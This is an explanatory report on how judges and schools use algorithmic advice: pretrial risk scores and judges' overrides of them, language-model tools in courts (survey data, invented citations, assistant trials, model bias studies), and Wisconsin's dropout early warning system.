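| B | 80 | 12 (15%) | 12 (15%) | 0 |
| C | 80 | 16 (20%) | 12 (15%) | +5 points |
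| D | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 12 (15%) | −2.5 points |

Judges A and B both override the algorithm, A by jailing more people than it recommends and B by jailing fewer, but both predict misconduct as well as it does. The people Judge D releases have a higher misconduct rate than those A releases, yet D is the better predictor. If the algorithm had released as many people as she did, their misconduct rate would have been 15%, which is higher than the rate among the people she released.

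Fixing the release rate also avoids the question of how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, because false negatives and false positives then rise or fall together. D and the algorithm each jail 20 people. D releases two fewer people who go on to cause problems than the algorithm does, so she must jail two more such people and two fewer harmless ones.

The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem remains. Angelova and colleagues needed to know how many people with scores below a given cutoff would misbehave if judges released all of them. As in New York, judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants, so the researchers could get the answer directly from any judge who released everyone below the cutoff. Where no judge did, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of this group that the judge released, drew a line through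 the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the published version of their study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The figures that follow are from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share (standard error 0.5).

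The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The random comparison depends heavily on the extended line. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The line implies a rate of 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them much safer than the people judges did release. A curved line gives 13.5% for everyone, which implies a rate of about 2% for the jailed group, and that is hard to believe. The margins of error are wide enough that the jailed group could have been the riskier one.

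The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. In a more cautious version of the analysis, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated a range for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, such as the cost of an assault rather than a murder for offences against people, so this check may underrate a judge who is trying to prevent a rare killing. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crime.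 At least 74% of judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group when the researchers split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges who performed well or badly in the first half of the data tended to do so again in the second. A judge predicted from the first half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

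To find out how the judges differed, the working paper compares those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with everyone else. The second group is therefore larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and may include a few judges who were slightly worse than it. The second group's average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the first group's was 3.5 points above it.

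The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar records. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm used. If the judges had decided as the model predicted, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' had worse results. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The better judges used it well, while the others' use of it added noise to their decisions.

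The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on file, such as a perceived threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to race.

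Weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated bad news. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The effect soon wore off. Angelova and colleagues think the shocking case was fresh in the judges' minds, but fear of blame could produce the same pattern.

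Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' results. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If those conditions kept some people out of trouble, the method would count the benefit as skill in choosing whom to release.

The better judges did not clearly differ from the others in experience, gender, race, political party, or whether they had a law degree or had worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but with this many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance. A court therefore has no obvious way to identify in advance the judges whose overrides it should trust.

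### Why the Dane County result looks different

In Dane County, following the recommendation in every case would have produced more needless cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions did. The study that found most judges do worse than an algorithm made a different comparison, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

The two studies differ most in how they treat the release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's rule as written, although it was much stricter than the county's commissioners. Angelova and colleagues' method would first have relaxed the rule until it recommended cash bail as rarely as the commissioners imposed it. That would have removed many of the needless recommendations of cash bail, and the result would no longer have depended on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

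In the mid-Atlantic city, the rule was about as strict as the judges. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and 17% stayed in jail. The working paper estimates a misconduct rate of 13.8% among everyone the algorithm recommended for release, compared with 15.9% among people the judges released, so following the recommendations as written would probably have reduced misconduct.

The algorithms also differed. The city built its own score, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. This score predicted almost as well as a machine-learning model. Dane County used the PSA, which may have predicted poorly there.

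The commissioners probably had more private information than the city's judges because they heard from lawyers on both sides. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and prosecutors almost never attended. The Dane County trial also relied largely on one commissioner, who may have been as good as the best tenth of judges elsewhere. The trial doesn't show that most judges can improve on a well-made score, and the city's results don't justify adopting every rule a court is offered.

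### Judges who rarely follow advice to release

Most overrides of release advice make a decision harsher, so it matters whether the extra strictness prevents crime. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges who often followed such advice with judges who rarely did. About 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

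Judges who followed the advice at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at low rates, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the strict judges could release more people without harming public safety if they followed the advice more often. This is a reasonable inference if both groups of judges handle similar cases. The strict judges' additional detention did not appear to make anyone safer, but this doesn't prove that they predicted badly. They may have jailed many people who would have caused no trouble, or time in jail may have made some people more likely to offend later, cancelling out the crimes it prevented.

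The judges' reasons for overriding the tool were partly visible in the records. Judges often gave more weight than the tool did to a defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation between judges with anything they could observe about them.

New York City shows how far practice can drift from advice. Since late 2019, the city has used a new tool, the Release Assessment, to predict whether people will come to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 first court appearances from 2021 to 2023. "Release" in this table means release on recognizance, with no bail and no supervision:

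| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release | Judges granted release when the tool recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

When the tool recommended release for someone accused of a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed release recommendations 72% of the time, compared with 39 to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

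Goh and colleagues argue that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool has already counted, and that a violent charge does not make a defendant less likely to return to court. But although New York's bail law is meant to get defendants back to court, it also requires judges to consider other factors. Since 2022, these have included any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Some judges may be weighing these factors as the law requires, or quietly trying to prevent violence, rather than misjudging who will return to court.

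The evidence that the overridden advice was right is also incomplete. Among people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. That figure leaves out the people whom judges kept in jail against the tool's advice.

The New York records also cannot show whether judges looked at the advice. Goh and colleagues point out that judges may have agreed with the tool by coincidence in misdemeanour cases and disagreed with it in felony cases.

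### How judges describe their use of scores

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and spent 50 hours watching bail hearings in one of those courts. The judges used the risk scores selectively, depending on what they needed in a particular case.

Some judges relied on the score when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Brown, said he would look into the reasons for a high score if he could, but that the number was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. He therefore relied on the score most when he was least able to notice a mistake and override it.

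Others overrode it because of the charge. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also thought scores didn't account for the danger of guns with extended magazines. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score. She ordered the man detained because he had carried such a gun. She may have been less concerned with how likely he was to commit another crime than with how serious that crime could be, which a score for the chance of a new arrest does not measure.

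Judges also used scores to defend decisions they had already reached. Judge Hall admitted citing the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". Several others, who feared seeing a released defendant in the news, cited the score when it supported their decision and began their explanation with "despite" when it did not. Esthappan found that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score supported, which may help explain why so many overrides in New York were harsher.

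In some courts, judges disregard scores. Esthappan describes research by the sociologist Angèle Christin in a southern courtroom where judges saw risk scores as a way to monitor them and take the skill out of their work, and effectively ignored them. Judges in Pennsylvania called the sentencing score useless, but *Ghosting the Machine* attributes their neglect of it mainly to how the courts worked rather than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports judges receive before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it. Judges who never take in a score aren't really overriding it, and a more accurate score wouldn't change their decisions.

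These accounts rely on what judges were willing to tell a researcher. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Court records from New York show much less agreement in felony cases, although that doesn't prove judges elsewhere answered inaccurately.

The advice can also change before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate a bail score and may override its recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Some officers said they also influenced the inputs or the result informally. For example, the Virginia score depends partly on whether a defendant is employed for at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he cared whether someone had regular work, not whether they paid tax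 on it. In such cases, a judge who follows the recommendation may be following an officer's judgement rather than the algorithm's unaltered result.

Virginia's score also requires an interview in jail. Officers suspected that some jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A defendant without an interview had no score, and a judge could take that as a sign of refusal to cooperate.

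### Unequal responses to the same advice

Even if a tool makes similar recommendations for different groups, judges may follow them more often for one group than another. The New York tool recommended release for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges responded as follows:

| Defendant | Released on recognizance | Bail or detention |
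|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 39% |
| White | 43% | 29% |

After Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other recorded facts, Black defendants were still 9 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be granted release. Judges' use of those facts could therefore account for about half of the original 17-point gap. The remaining gap might reflect bias, or details missing from the records, such as what the prosecutor asked for. In Virginia, judges' departures from the sentencing score also worked against Black defendants.

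Angelova and colleagues examined one cause more closely in the mid-Atlantic study. After a judge heard an unrelated case in which the defendant was accused of serious violence, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, although the judge had learned nothing new about them. The researchers also estimate that about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have, among people equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so a court would not necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

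Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 American judges fictional cases to sentence, which removed the doubt that court records always leave about whether two defendants were alike. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the judge either received a risk assessment or did not.

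In a fictional case described in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making*, seeing a risk assessment made judges less likely to lock up an affluent defendant but more likely to lock up a poor one. One possible reason is that judges treat poverty as grounds for sympathy when they see no score, but as a sign of risk when a score draws their attention to the chance of another crime. A fictional case can't show how large the effect would be in court, where judges hear lawyers and face the person they are sentencing.

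Race similarly affected how Green and Chen's participants, who were not judges, responded to advice about high-risk defendants. Checking that a score treats two groups alike therefore does not show that the people using it will do the same.

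## Judges who use language models for research and drafting

A judge can override a risk score they disagree with, but a language model's summary of a case is harder to override because it determines which facts the judge sees. If a landlord sues for four months' unpaid rent and the summary leaves out a receipt showing that the tenant paid for one of them, a judge who reads only the summary has no reason to look for the receipt. A draft order influences the judge more than a summary does, because it also supplies the reasons for the decision.

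Advice from a language model is also harder to check than a bail score, because no later event shows whether a ruling on a debt or a contract was correct. An appeal court may reverse the ruling, but many losing parties never appeal, and a reversal shows only that other judges disagreed. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the outcome, such as the answer that several careful reviewers agree on.

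### How many judges use language models

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 judges from 1,738 active US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. The most widely used tools were the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database (38%), and ChatGPT (29%).

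Few judges reported using AI to write rulings or reach decisions:

| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, articles and other documents not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

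Only two judges reported each of the last two uses.

The survey's margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a result near 50%, but that accounts only for random sampling error. Almost four in five of the sampled judges did not answer, and they may use AI more or less than those who did. If none of the non-respondents used it, 14% of the sample would be users. Only six appeals judges answered, and the survey excluded state judges, who are most of the judges in the United States.

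The answers were also inconsistent. About half the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just reported using a listed tool. Some may not think of a search feature as AI. Of the judges who answered for others in their chambers, 40% reported that those people used AI for legal research. Judges may not know what their staff do, though, and a few said they did not know whether their staff used AI at all.

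### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

*Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report by Wu, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses AI. He usually starts preparing for a hearing by giving the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline that would take his clerks up to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. After deciding a case in an area of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling.

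Two state judges, Christopher Patterson in Florida and Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles, told Wu that they also decide first and then edit a draft. Jessner is testing a tool that the start-up Learned Hand makes for judges. Her court began a one-year pilot in 2026 and limits the tool to certain civil motions. The company says trial courts in ten other states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use it. Patterson's court is testing AI tools on both old and active cases.

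Some judges use language models during hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used one to research a question that had just come up.

A judge who decides before asking for a draft still chooses the winner, but a model can influence that choice earlier. Rodriguez's timeline comes before his decision, and so does legal research, the most common use in the survey. If the timeline leaves out an event or the search misses a precedent, the omission may change the decision without the judge noticing. Judges can also discover while writing out their reasons that the reasons don't support the decision, and those who only edit a draft may lose part of that check. One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey worried about glossing over a nuance that they would have caught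 by doing the work themselves. Another let clerks use AI for research but not to "reason or write for us".

### Invented citations in court orders

In 2025, two federal judges issued documents with errors from AI tools. Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey was hearing a securities class action, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi was hearing a challenge to the state education board's teaching policies. Wu reports that the documents cited cases that don't exist, misdescribed the plaintiffs' allegations and attributed false quotations to them. The judges said a clerk and an intern had used AI. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes, and the judges corrected the documents.

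The judges' chambers failed to catch the errors. The person using the tool should have looked up every case, and someone should have checked the document again before the court issued it. An invented case is one of the easiest errors to find, since anyone can search for it in a legal database, but a reader has to go back to the complaint to notice a misdescribed allegation. The lawyers could notice this more easily because they knew the case, but a defendant without a lawyer might not have noticed anything wrong.

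A draft can also look finished when it isn't. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee remarked that their work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and found incorrect judicial panels, missing signatures and a legal provision that does not exist.

Judges in the federal survey gave similar examples. One judge's clerk finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a court transcript included a witness who never testified. The second story is secondhand, but it describes an error that a citation check would miss.

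Tools that search a legal database before answering are less likely to produce fake cases, but they can still misstate what a real case decided. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes on 17 to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

### How well people check the advice

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could help people review requests for default judgments. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the plaintiff without a hearing. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so court staff have to find any defects in the claims themselves. They review as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend an average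 of about four minutes on each.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before the judgment.

They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It marks whether a claim meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned half the reviews to students with the assistant and half to students without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers took as correct the majority view of three trained human assistants, who each reviewed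 every case independently.

With the assistant, average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time to check each of the seven requirements fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

The accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake that hurt different people. Missing a defect harms the debtor, while rejecting a valid claim harms the company. The published rates make it possible to work out the number of each, for 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without:

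| Requirement | Defects to find | Found without / with assistant | Valid claims wrongly rejected without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and recent enough to sue | 32 | 29 / 31 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 9 |
| Request does not exceed the original complaint | 18 | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance proven | 14 | 11 / 12 | 26 / 9 |
| Ownership of the debt proven | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |

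Across these five requirements, students with the assistant found eight more defects and rejected valid claims 58 fewer times, so most of the improvement favoured the companies. This may not be the help the court needs most, because its staff seem to make the opposite mistake of failing to reject defective requests. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

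The assistant benefited debtors most clearly by helping students catch requests that went beyond the original complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. But students using the assistant also rejected more valid claims, so overall accuracy on this requirement hardly changed. The numbers are too small to estimate the benefit reliably.

About 7% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues analysed those cases separately, as a test for automation bias should. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they generally did slightly worse on those cases than students without it. Some accepted a wrong answer on a question they would probably have got right alone. The gains from correct advice were larger than these losses.

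Court staff might respond differently. They have more experience than the students but less than half the time the students were allowed, which could make them check less. The experiment also doesn't show how much the quotations helped, because no group received recommendations without them.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students different kinds of machine assistance with legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting passages cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, whereas a reader who doubts a summary still has to find the relevant passage.

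### A trial with sitting judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the national judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
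|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

In court records, districts with more judges in the targeted-training group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of an average district's total.

This implies a large effect for each judge. The 118 courts in the trial had an average of about ten judges in the targeted-training group. If ten judges resolved the extra 1,848 cases, each resolved about 185 more a year, 13% above the average judge's 1,380. If the median district had fewer than ten such judges, the increase per judge would have to be larger. The records cover whole districts, so they don't show whether the judges with JudgeGPT resolved the extra cases.

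The evidence on quality is weaker. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more exposure, but people may not appeal for many reasons. Mehmood and colleagues had a GPT model compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the study began, and the model rated the later ones slightly better. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared pairs of opinions without knowing which was which. Their combined assessment agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

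This suggests that the model's ratings measure something lawyers recognise as good writing and reasoning. But a clear, well-organised judgment can still rest on a misreading of the evidence. The judges also submitted the opinions themselves, so they may have chosen their better ones. None of these measures shows whether the right party won more often, or whether judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong.

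Training judges to use JudgeGPT led them to use it about four times as much as judges who took the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions and used it more to improve their writing and summarise text. A judge can easily check an edited paragraph against the original, but may have to redo the research to check an answer about the law.

### How the models themselves decide cases

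The quality of a draft also depends on what influences the model's conclusions. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. None of the prompts Posner and Saran tried made GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

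This doesn't mean that GPT-4o was the better judge, because although courts are supposed to follow precedent, the law sometimes leaves room for mercy. A draft that emphasises precedent could help correct a judge who is moved by a sympathetic defendant, or it could make the judge overlook a good reason for leniency. The result comes from one fictional case and a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

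Other irrelevant details can influence models. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. She changed one detail at a time and compared the models' answers with results from earlier studies of people:

| Comparison | Difference in the models' answers | Difference in people's answers |
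|---|---|---|
| Moral character of a student whose classmate broke her iPad, compared with the same student when nothing happened (9-point scale) | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher | 0.5 points higher |
| Compensation from a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 1.6 to 3.1 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Sentence for a doctor who stole from patients, compared with a receptionist | 0.3 years shorter to 1.1 years longer | 0.7 years longer |
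| Likelihood of a death sentence when an expert witness came from Ohio State, compared with Yale (10-point scale) | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers for the last two comparisons. The models mostly showed less prestige bias than people, but they favoured victims at least as much as people did. The study was small, with only ten usable answers per question from each model, and the human figures come from experiments with different cases. The makers of all five models have since released newer ones.

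The models' answers also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the compensation case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and the models' ratings for a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. A judge who asks only once may not realise how different the next answer could be.

Lawyers' arguments may sway a model too much. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". Judges have to be open to persuasion for a hearing to have any point, but the result of a case shouldn't depend mainly on who has the better lawyer.

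Suttle and Lillis (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Some language models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others decided the cases. Suppose a model rules for the claimant 80% of the time when the claimant has the stronger advocate, but 30% when the defendant does. The advocates account for that 50-percentage-point difference, because the facts and the law are the same. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a better advocate may raise a better legal point, so Suttle and Lillis also tested whether legal content or presentation mattered more.

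Hard cases like these have no agreed right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used a task that had a known answer: they hid a term of a real contract and asked people and models to predict what it said. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Judges face a similar task when a contract doesn't cover the event that caused the dispute.

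The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. They still did better than every group of people on the unusual terms. A judge might benefit from seeing the model's prediction, but should trust it less if the rest of the contract suggests an unusual deal. The test used terms that the parties had agreed on, whereas in a real dispute over a missing term, they may never have agreed on one.

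## Warning systems that flag students at risk

A judge has to decide on bail with or without a risk score, but a school can do nothing after learning that a student is at risk. An early warning system can therefore be accurate and still have no effect. These systems are common in American schools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some version of an early warning system by the 2014–15 school year.

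### From an absence to a graduation

The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), built for high schools, uses rules simple enough to check by hand. It flags students who miss at least 10% of instructional time, fail any course, have a grade point average below 2.0, are suspended even once, or fall behind on the credits needed to move up (THE Journal, *Study*, 2017).

Suppose a ninth-grader has missed nine of the first 80 school days and failed algebra. EWIMS only compares these facts, which the school already has on record, with its cutoffs, and it gives her two flags. The prediction rests on earlier research showing that students like her are less likely to graduate. Under the process described in REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a team of staff then reviews and interprets the data, assigns her some help and monitors her progress. If the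 team learns that she takes a younger brother to school each morning, it might arrange an earlier drop-off for him and tutoring for her. The school won't know for more than three years whether she graduates on time.

A correct flag can fail to help a student for several reasons. Staff may never open the report, or they may already be helping her. They may have no tutor to offer, or the tutoring may not work. Suppose a system flags 100 students. Staff open the reports for 70 of them, are already helping 40 of those, and can find help for 15 of the other 30. If that help leads one in five of those 15 to graduate instead of dropping out, three more students graduate for every 100 flagged, an effect most studies would be too small to detect.

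### Wisconsin's statewide system

DEWS, the dropout warning system that Wisconsin launched in 2012, provides the largest body of evidence on a system in everyday use. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each labelled green, yellow or red, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). About 11% of students were labelled red (high risk) and 6% yellow (moderate risk). The main users were high school counsellors, who used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with the red group but did not require it.

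The labels sorted students well. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders and found that nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, higher than the range reported for pretrial tools. But they were poorly calibrated, because more than 60% of students with a score of 60 graduated.

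Much less is clear about what schools did with the labels. Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged in to DEWS at least once a year. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates used it more. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that small rural districts had less use for it because their teachers know the students personally. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

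### The effect of a red label

Perdomo and colleagues estimated whether the labels helped by using a regression discontinuity, the method that Sloan and colleagues applied to a policy change in Texas, but with a cutoff in the score instead of a date. DEWS gave a student a red label when even the top of the margin of error around their score was below 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for almost everyone near the cutoff, so students got a red label if they scored below about 75.5. Students just below and just above this cutoff have nearly the same risk, and the two groups had similar attendance, incomes and ethnic backgrounds. If the red label led schools to help students, and the help worked, graduation rates should be higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

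Among 1,888 students within 1 point of the cutoff, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. A yellow label instead of a green one raised graduation by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

Perdomo and colleagues say their conclusions are not sensitive to how close to the cutoff students have to be, but the size of the estimate is:

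| Distance from the cutoff | Students | Estimated effect of a red label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 |
| Up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2 to 11.6 |
| Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |

The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of this range. A gain of 5 points is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, and a change of colour with no prescribed help is unlikely to have an effect that large.

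The comparison also measures the effect of the label, not of DEWS as a whole. If a counsellor read the scores and ignored the colours, they would treat students on either side of the line alike, and the estimate would be zero even if the scores had helped both. Perdomo and colleagues tried to exclude schools that never looked at the reports by keeping only districts where staff logged in every year. But the login records begin in 2018, after all these students had left eighth grade, so they can't show whether anyone opened the reports when the students entered high school.

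### Whether the state needed individual scores

DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student and school. Perdomo and colleagues tested how much the facts about individual students added to the predictions. They trained one model on all the facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then used each model to pick the 11% of students at highest predicted risk from about 40,000 who were not in the training data.

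Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who wasn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces five more graduates per 100 students in either group.

The argument depends on that assumption, but help may work only for students who would otherwise have dropped out. Of every 100 students the full model picks, 39 will not graduate on time, compared with 32 for the school-level model. If help enables one in eight of these students to graduate, the full model leads to 4.9 more graduates and the school-level model to 4.0, so the individual data would make the same spending about a fifth more effective. But the students picked by the school-level model had better attendance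 and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

School-level targeting misses students who are struggling in good schools. About 10% of the tested students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not picked by the school-level model. But targeting schools also makes other remedies possible, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and a state can find such schools without a machine-learning model. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying these lessons to places that may be very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

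### False alarms by race

The Markup reported that DEWS predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white ones. Perdomo and colleagues similarly found that almost 70% of students with a red label graduated on time. Whether that makes the label wrong depends on how staff read it. The state set the threshold at a 78.5% chance of graduating, so most students below it were still likely to graduate. But a teacher who sees "high risk" in red beside a child's name could easily take it as a forecast that the child will drop out.

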